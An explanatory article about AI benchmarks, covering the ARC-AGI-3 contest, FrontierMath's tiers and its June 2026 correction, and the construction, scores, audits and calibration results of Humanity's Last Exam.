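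The adapter preserves hidden reasoning, but much of its benefit may come from the fuller record of past moves it also keeps. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which leaves little or no hidden reasoning to preserve.

It is still disputed whether a harness like Schema reveals an ability or supplies one. Zeng and colleagues argue that the models already had the ability to understand unfamiliar games and needed the right harness to use it. But ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test whether a model can form a theory, test it and plan from it, and Schema's designers built that routine into the software. A model that needs Schema to follow the routine has therefore shown less than one that follows it unprompted.

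GPT-6 Astra partly adopted it without instructions from a harness. ARC Prize saw the model turn unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invent its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. In the technical paper, ARC Prize had predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning had done.

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of the AGI era, according to The Next Web. ARC Prize called it a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4.

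### The contest

As in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, entrants had to work offline, but they could build any harness. Tufa Labs won a trial contest with three hidden games in summer 2025, scoring 12.58%. Its system, a small neural network, learned which actions would change the picture and explored until it happened on a winning sequence.

By June 2026 the same team led the main contest with Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize's announcement of the mid-contest prizes, the model wrote and ran Python code to play each game. The harness, The Duck, deleted the oldest messages as it ran, much like the official harness that OpenAI had criticised. Tufa Labs found that adding hand-made tools lowered the score and that most of its gains came from better models and from showing the model images of the game.

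Tufa Labs won the final in December with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Its system, which runs offline, scored about two points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did with the standard harness, but the scores are not directly comparable because the contest uses the fully private games.

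## FrontierMath: unpublished research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch AI has published only a dozen of them. Unlike the ARC-AGI puzzles, which people can attempt without training, these problems require years of it. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

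The best models solved under 2% of the problems when FrontierMath was released. By the end of September 2026, one model had solved every private problem in the hardest part of the test. Some of that rise came from Epoch AI correcting or removing 42% of the problems in June 2026.

### Problems with answers a program can check

Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. These tiers made up 20%, 40% and 40% of the main set of 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. In mid-2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that can take experts weeks, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

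Epoch AI uses problems whose answer is a definite object, such as a whole number, a matrix or an exact formula, so a program can check it. Mathematicians mostly write proofs, which take an expert's time to check. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, and the program awards one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

The answer also has to be hard to guess, which rules out many good problems. One puzzle from a Hungarian school competition, quoted in the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, asks whether a grasshopper can land on every positive whole number exactly once while the lengths of its jumps also include every positive whole number exactly once. Proving the answer takes ingenuity, but a random guess of yes or no is right half the time. FrontierMath's designers wanted a random guess to succeed less than 1% of the time, according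 to Best of AI's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike*. One of the public problems had the answer 281,718,171,540 before Epoch AI corrected its wording. Because guesses so rarely succeed, scores need no correction for chance, unlike those on GPQA.

The mathematician Evan Chen contrasts this design with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students whose problems avoid specialised knowledge and long calculations. FrontierMath problems use both freely. Since computers calculate quickly, a problem can be hard to solve and still have an answer that is easy to check.

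One of the first public samples concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture, which is about the remainders left when the powers of a number are divided by a prime. Dividing the first six powers of 3 by the prime 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The remainder 1 first appears at the sixth power, so 3 has order 6 for the prime 7. The first three powers of 2 leave 2, 4 and 1, so 2 has order 3. The number 3 is called a primitive root of 7 because its powers leave every possible remainder except zero. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that 2, for example, is a primitive root of infinitely many primes.

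A simple program can't grade an argument about infinitely many primes, so the problem's author turned the subject into a calculation with an exact answer. The sample problem uses a modified order, a set of primes and a quantity d, all of which depend on a cut-off x. The author had heard of models whose approaches gave approximately correct answers, but approximate answers score zero.

The sample problem made no sense as first published, because its set of primes was probably infinite and the formula for d was therefore meaningless. Restricting the set to primes below x would not have fixed it. The order of a number modulo a prime is always smaller than the prime, so the problem's existing cut-off would then have had no effect. The forum poster spotted the fault in five minutes, after the sample had been public for four months. The problem's author corrected the formula for d and thanked the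 poster, but thought the models had understood the intended question from the context.

In Epoch AI's harness, a model can reason and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It has one million tokens and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Until November 2025, the token limit was a tenth as large. GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% with ten times the tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). It had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems under the old limit, so some of the gain was probably luck.

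The standard harness described there had no web search, though Epoch AI considers searching fair because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look up papers too. Search helped ChatGPT Agent, which in October 2025 was the only system in Epoch AI's collection of runs with a search tool and had solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

### Scores on Tiers 1–3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that a preview of its reasoning model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems (Fortune, 2025). Mark Chen, a senior researcher at the company, said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used far more computation per problem than usual. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%.

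The two runs used different versions of the model and different sets of problems. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper and more useful in general. OpenAI had tested on 180 problems from an early version of the set, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score, but the headlines used the higher one.

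The smaller model o3-mini also had a gap between its two scores. OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool, and Epoch AI measured 11%. The larger share of Tier 3 problems in the later problem set, 40% compared with 25%, explains almost none of this gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems, so it must have solved about 33% of the others. At those rates, the harder mix would lower its score by only one point. More computation and a better harness in OpenAI's evaluation are likelier explanations.

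The table shows scores on Tiers 1–3, with OpenAI's own run of o3 marked.

| Published | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at release | under 2% | 1 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, run by OpenAI | over 25% | 1, early set |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 1 |
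| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 2 |

The April 2026 row comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site, which had not confirmed whether Epoch AI ran the test. The highest published score reached 50% in March 2026, 16 months after the benchmark's release, and was 87% in June.

To get a human baseline, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about forty outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists. Eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%), each of which at least one team also solved.

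Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark and got about 30% for an average team and 52% for all the teams combined. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, and it scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores are probably too high as well. Each team lacked specialists in some of the subjects. The top of the human baseline range is about 50%, which GPT-5.4 Pro matched in March 2026.

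### Scores on Tier 4

| Published | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | 1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |
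| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 2 |

In version 1, Epoch AI tested models on 48 private problems. Each was worth about two percentage points, so technical failures could change a score noticeably. Eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts hit network or server errors, and Epoch AI generally marked such attempts wrong. The usual harness kept timing out with GPT-5.2 Pro, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

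The highest score on Tier 4 passed 50% in June 2026, about 11 months after the tier's release, and 90% in early September, after 14 months. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies Epoch AI's published data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a run that began on 29 September.

The test still separates weaker models. In mid-October the five best models on that leaderboard scored between 87.8% and 100%, which gives about 0.41 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, below their threshold of 0.7. Gemini 4 Argon scored 78%, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 46.3% and Grok 4.7 scored 17.1%.

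### The June 2026 correction

Epoch AI first estimated that about 7% of the problems had a serious error, such as an ambiguous question, a wrong answer or a faulty checking program. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. In January 2026 it found two faulty problems in Tier 4 and one public problem whose statement was wrong. Several models had correctly answered that public problem as written, but the grader had marked them wrong.

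On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI checked the flags by hand and released version 2 on 12 June. It had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338, of which 12 are public.

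The audit left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 31 of the 50 in Tier 4 unchanged. If correct solutions to the faulty problems never matched the answer key, a perfect system would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4 before the audit.

By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the private Tiers 1–3 problems at least once, over more than a hundred runs, which suggests that they were already near the first of those ceilings. Some of the problems they solved may have been flawed. The Artin problem's author, for example, thought that models had solved it despite its faulty formula. But 57% is close enough to the ceiling to suggest that few sound problems remained that no model had solved. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% could have been as much as 66% of the sound problems, so models may have reached 50% in late 2025 rather than March 2026.

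The record on Tier 4 rose from 40% in April 2026 to 88% in June, and Epoch AI replaced the test in between. Two models have scores on both versions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.5% (6 of 48) | 19.5% (8 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | about 75% (31 of 41) |

GPT-5.5's two scores, which are 40 points apart, come from gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, which reported the model's launch in April, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the corrected test. Taken at face value, the switch to the corrected test accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5.5's old score and Fable 5's new one.

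However, the corrected key can't explain all of GPT-5.5's gain. If the model solved the same 17 problems as before and all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, it would score 29 of 41, or 71%. It more likely solves corrected problems at the same rate as sound ones, which is 17 of about 30 private problems, or 57%. The rest of the gain probably came from different settings, since the version 2 score is from Epoch AI's harness at maximum reasoning effort.

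GPT-5 Pro's scores fit the same calculation. The January corrections had already raised its version 1 score to seven of 48. Seven of about 30 is 23%, close to the 19.5% the model scored on the new version.

By this method, GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the April record with 19 of 48 problems, would score about 63% on version 2. The correction would then account for roughly 23 of the 48 percentage points gained between April and June. Changes to the test probably account for between half and three-quarters of the apparent gain on Tier 4, and better models and more computation account for the rest.

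On Tiers 1–3, the correction could account for the entire rise from 52% to 87%. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52% is about 151 of the 290 private problems, and only about 166 of the 290 were sound. If all its correct answers were on sound problems, it solved about 90% of the sound ones, which is no worse than Fable 5's result on the new version. Models probably also matched the answer key on some faulty problems, in which case some of the gain was real. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the order of the models barely changed, so comparisons between models tested on the old version remain useful.

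An AI-assisted review could have favoured the models if reviewers looked mainly at problems where strong models disagreed with the key, because they would have found the errors that lowered scores and missed any that raised them. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is some reassurance for Tier 4, because a correct solution would almost never match a wrong twelve-digit answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections as of 17 November.

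### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 main problems after Nat Friedman, an investor, funded a pilot. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

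Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing it without permission, which Epoch AI received only shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. After a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the problems for training.

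Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath material from OpenAI to make an independent check possible. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by March 2026 OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the others.

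| Model | Problems | Solutions held by OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the difference is the opposite of what that theory predicts. Both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, and so did GPT-5 Pro, which solved five of the withheld 20 over two runs and three of the other 28. The withheld problems may have been easier or contained fewer errors. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 needed correction or removal, so an uneven spread of faulty problems could produce gaps of this size.

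On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on problems whose solutions were withheld. Epoch AI reports that neither this gap nor the model's other one is statistically significant. But only 53 problems have withheld solutions, so the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 7.6 points, and a real advantage of that size would usually go undetected. The comparison can therefore rule out wholesale memorisation but not a modest benefit from having the solutions.

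Withholding solutions is also a weaker safeguard than withholding problems, because a company that has the problems can have its own experts or models solve them. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would own and see even the text of the problems in the planned hold-out set.

As with ARC-AGI's semi-private sets, testing a commercial model means sending the problems to its developer. To avoid this, Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's machines. When it tested GPT-5.2 Pro manually, it entered all 48 private Tier 4 problems on OpenAI's website, including the 20 it had withheld from the company, but not their solutions.

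Competitors' scores are better evidence that OpenAI's access to the problems was not decisive. Anthropic had no agreement giving it the problems, yet its Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected test in June 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% on Tier 4 in September, within five points of OpenAI's best model.

### Reaching the answer without a proof

A correct number does not show that the solver could prove it. Suppose straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same point inside it. One to five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31 regions, not the 32 that doubling would predict. Someone who fits a fourth-degree polynomial to the first five numbers will correctly predict 31, and also 5,036 regions for 20 points. That person has proved nothing, but would get full marks from a program that checks only the final number.

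Models solved some FrontierMath problems by taking shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved. He judged both solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

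FrontierMath problems vary in how well they resist shortcuts. The contributor who wrote the Artin sample treated resistance to guessing as a strict requirement, but recalled that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had not fully absorbed it. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes a remark attributing most of the Tier 3 "solutions" at the time of o3 to heuristic shortcuts.

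Tests of written proofs gave much lower scores in early 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked reasoning models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model scored under 5%. Because o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had expected it to win an IMO gold medal easily. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former IMO silver medallist, reported that o3-mini apparently could not solve a single recent IMO problem. The model also could not solve the grasshopper puzzle, which five Hungarian pupils aged about 14 or 15 had solved that December.

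The post's author suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed little insight once a solver knew the field. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini support this, since a model that solves 28% of research-level problems and 33% of easier ones is probably solving the ones that happen to be routine. The author argued that a score of 60% could then reflect either a small improvement or a researcher's ability, and that outsiders could not tell which.

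Checking only the final answer can also be harsher than marking a proof. Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem that requires seven separate steps and ends in a large whole number. He analysed eleven AI attempts at it. Only one reached the right number, though together the attempts covered most of the solution. A human marker would have given many of them partial credit.

All-or-nothing marking can make progress look sudden on problems like this. If a model gets each of the seven steps right 71% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all seven in about 9% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes them in about 70%. A moderate gain in reliability would therefore raise the score sharply without the model learning any new mathematics.

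A number is also harder to fake than an argument. Scientific American describes a weekend that mathematicians spent trying to beat o4-mini with hard problems. One of them, Yang-Hui He, complained that the model had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it stated everything so confidently that people might believe it. Confidence makes no difference when an answer is checked against a key, but a model can still get the point by making an unproved assumption that happens to be true. One contributor, whose problem models had not solved by January 2026, thought they kept failing because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. The assumption was false for his problem, so their answers were wrong.

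Some problem authors checked whether the solutions reflected understanding. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, Hass proposed a harder version, which the model also solved. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed another solution favourably but thought its written explanation somewhat lacked rigour.

By 2026 models had also become much better at proofs. In June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right in the second round of First Proof, a test of AI's usefulness for research mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 that month, but the two tests use different problems, so the lower First Proof score doesn't necessarily mean that proofs are harder for models. In September OpenAI published a proof, found with GPT-6 Astra's help,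 that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. Epoch AI's successor test, FrontierMath Erdős, accepts only complete proofs or disproofs that a computer can check.

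## Humanity's Last Exam: a large expert question collection

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and anyone can download them. FrontierMath covers only mathematics, and Epoch AI keeps almost all of its problems private. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI released HLE in January 2025, when leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, was one of the organisers. Scale AI says on its leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), that it meant the exam to be the last academic test of its kind for AI.

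Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. The rest cover biology and medicine (11%), computer science (10%), physics (9%), the humanities and social sciences (9%), chemistry (7%), engineering (4%) and other subjects (9%). One question asks for every closed syllable (one that ends in a consonant sound) in a verse of Psalm 104, based on recent research into how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew. Another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscle supports. The answer is a small whole number, so a lucky guess is much more likely than on FrontierMath.

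### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers invited experts worldwide to write questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed.

Each question had to be original, have one clear answer and be hard to answer with a quick web search. Its writer also had to explain the answer in full. About three-quarters of the questions ask for an exact short answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. About 14% include an image.

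For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question went forward if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding options, and try again.

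The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then read each of these one to three times and helped the writers improve them, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the final questions. They kept some private to check later whether models had overfitted to the public ones.

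The public exam shrank after its release. An early abstract on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 3,000 questions, and the leaderboard page lists 2,700 public ones after review. The organisers then paid the public to report errors until 21 March 2025 and removed the errors that people correctly flagged. They also hand-checked questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and dropped any whose answer was easy to find online. After adding some replacements from a reserve, they finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025.

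### What the filter did to the first scores

At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used all four models to filter the questions, so they had already removed most of those the models could answer. The models did much better on the questions experts first thought of, and about 81% of attempts to get a question past them failed. An exact-answer question was rejected if even one model got it right. If the four models succeeded independently of each other, each would need to be right only about a third of the time to reject 81% of attempts. If they tended to succeed on the same questions, each would have to be right more often.

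Filtering with four models instead of one removes more of the questions that models answer correctly only some of the time. If each model independently has a 50% chance on a question, all four fail it only one time in sixteen. Some of these questions still pass the filter. Suppose half of the submitted questions are beyond all four models, and each model has a 20% chance on each of the others. All of the first half pass, along with 41% of the second. If the organisers then run the same models again, each scores about 6%, close to the real starting scores.

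Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have five or more options, so a system that guessed on those and failed everything else would score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that, which was possible because the filter had selected multiple-choice questions on which these models tended to choose wrong options.

A newer model may know different facts and make different mistakes, so it could score higher than the models used to filter the questions without being better overall. Two results suggest this effect was small. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released after the filtering, was about as good as o1 on many other tests. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1's 8.0% on the full exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, released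 months after the exam, still scored only 7.8%. The filter could therefore explain most of a rise from 3% to 8%, but almost certainly not most of a rise from 8% to 25%.

### Scores with and without tools

The table lists scores with and without tools separately. The organisers measured the scores without tools for models up to GPT-5. The other scores come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which tested their own models.

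| Published | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | – |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | – | 26.6% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | – | 41.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% |
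| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |

The best score passed 50% by February 2026 with tools, a little over a year after the exam's release, and by April 2026 without tools, less than 15 months after release. Phan and colleagues had thought a score of 50% plausible by the end of 2025. The exam has no human baseline, and a useful one would be hard to collect because hardly anyone could answer questions in fields as different as Hebrew phonology and bird anatomy.

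The highest score quoted for any model is 74.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November 2026. The figure is quoted without a note on whether the model had tools. The top score rose by 9.5 points in seven months if it did, or by 17.4 points if it did not.

Leaderboards often mix scores achieved with and without tools. Codesota's tracker, *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 first with 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro third with 46.4%, but does not show which models could search. A gap of that size could come from tools alone. The tracker still describes the exam as having 3,000 questions.

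The first big jump, from o1's 8.0% to deep research's 26.6%, came within two weeks of the exam's release. Deep research is an OpenAI product that searches the web for several minutes before it answers, so tools account for part of the jump. It was also built on a stronger reasoning model than o1. OpenAI ran it before the organisers removed the questions that were easy to search for, so it may have gained points that later systems could not. Google's and Moonshot's research agents both scored 26.9%, according to another tracker, Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on HLE*.

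Longer reasoning helped models without tools up to about 16,000 tokens. When the organisers grouped the answers of six reasoning models by length, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling up to that length and then fell. The fall does not show that thinking longer made the answers worse, because models tend to spend the most tokens on the questions they find hardest and would get more of those wrong anyway.

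### What tools add

Search lets a model look up a fact it never learned, and code lets it calculate exactly or try every small case of a mathematics problem. For each of three models in the table, the same developer reported scores with and without tools. Tools raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro by 8.3 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 and Claude Mythos Preview by 7.9.

A stronger model has fewer failures left to fix, so the share of failures that tools turned into successes is a better comparison. It was 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, 22% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Mythos Preview. With a search engine, the models still failed most of the questions they had failed without one, as the organisers had intended when they removed searchable questions. Better models raised scores more than tools did. The score without tools rose by 16.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were released two months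 apart.

The benefit also depends on the model and the harness. InternAgent-1.5, a research agent that runs on other companies' models, scored 34.5% using o4-mini, which had scored about 18% alone on Scale AI's leaderboard. With Gemini 3 Pro, InternAgent-1.5 scored 40.9% on the text-only questions. In *HLE-Verified*, a check of the exam's answers, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 40.4% on those questions for Gemini 3 Pro alone. The same harness nearly doubled the weaker model's score but barely raised the stronger one's, although Google's own tools did help Gemini 3 Pro.

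Web search, unlike running code, may let a model find the exam's answers directly, because the questions, answers and explanations are all on the public web. Developers can block known copies, but people also discuss the questions on forums and in papers. If leaked answers explained all of Mythos Preview's gain from tools, the model would have found them for 18% of the questions it failed without tools. That is an upper limit, since some of the gain must come from ordinary searching and calculation.

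Search can also lower a model's score. The audits found that some official answers conflict with published research, so when a model looks up that research and answers accordingly, the grader marks the answer wrong.

Even when a model is tested without tools, its training data may have included the questions and their answers. Anthropic raised this possibility for Mythos Preview, noting that the model still did well on the exam when set to use little effort. A reasoning model should do noticeably worse with less time to think if it has to work out the answers, but not if it has memorized them. Scores on the private questions could show how much memorization contributes, but Scale AI had reported none as of August 2025.

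### Calibration: how confident models were in wrong answers

The organisers also prompted each model to give its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence should be correct. On an exam this hard, a well-calibrated model would mostly give low confidence.

To measure the mismatch, the organisers group answers with similar stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They square the gaps, average the squares with more weight on larger groups, and take the square root. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 10 right, and gives another 100 at 50% confidence and gets 20 right, the gaps are 80 and 30 percentage points. The calibration error is then about 60 points.

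GPT-4o's calibration error at release was 89 points, nearly the worst possible. GPT-5's was 50 in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 40 on the text-only questions in early 2026. Calibration error can fall because a model reports lower confidence or because it answers more questions correctly at the same confidence. A model that always reports 90% confidence has an error of 85 points if it scores 5% and 50 points if it scores 40%.

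Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error separates the two effects. The sum, shown in the last column of the table, is the highest average confidence the model could have stated. If the model was overconfident throughout, its real average was probably not far below the sum. Scores marked with an asterisk are from Zhai and colleagues and cover only the text questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
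|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%* | 45 | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%* | 56 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%* | 40 | 79% |

The calibration error of Google's models fell by 32 points, but higher accuracy can explain the whole drop, so their stated confidence may not have fallen at all. Stated confidence did fall in OpenAI's models between o1 and GPT-5, and it fell by less in Anthropic's models. GPT-5's stated confidence may still have averaged about 75%, while it answered a quarter of the questions correctly.

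Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the exam's official answers, which lead the grader to mark some confident, correct responses as wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 56 to 49.

### The audits

The filter that removed easy questions also let through questions with wrong answer keys. A question with a correct key reached the reviewers only if it was hard for the models, but an easy question with a wrong key could also get through, because a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model ever matched one. All 2,800 of these faulty questions would then be among the 13,000 that went to human review, making up 22% of them.

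The reviewers were then the only protection against wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed the errors when it tested an agent on the exam. It used its software and a team of experts to compare the official answers and explanations for the text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. The audit, which FutureHouse's *Research* page dates to 23 July 2025, found that 29% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence, with a stated margin of 3.7 points at 95% confidence. That margin looks too small, because a simple random sample would need about 580 questions to achieve it,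 and the exam has only about 450 in the two subjects. If 3.7 is really the standard error, the 95% range is about 22% to 36%.

An answer can be right even when its explanation conflicts with the literature. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) includes a disputed explanation about what snakeflies eat, which rules out some options by claiming that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. An encyclopedia of insects records that people introduced snakeflies there in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, but they did not become established. The explanation is therefore mistaken, but the options it rejects may still be wrong, since an insect that died out quickly may have left no record of its diet.

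Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper that September. Before release, they had run two rounds of checks, in each of which recruited students solved 200 questions in full. They used the first round to find and remove common types of bad question, and estimated from the second that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public exam.

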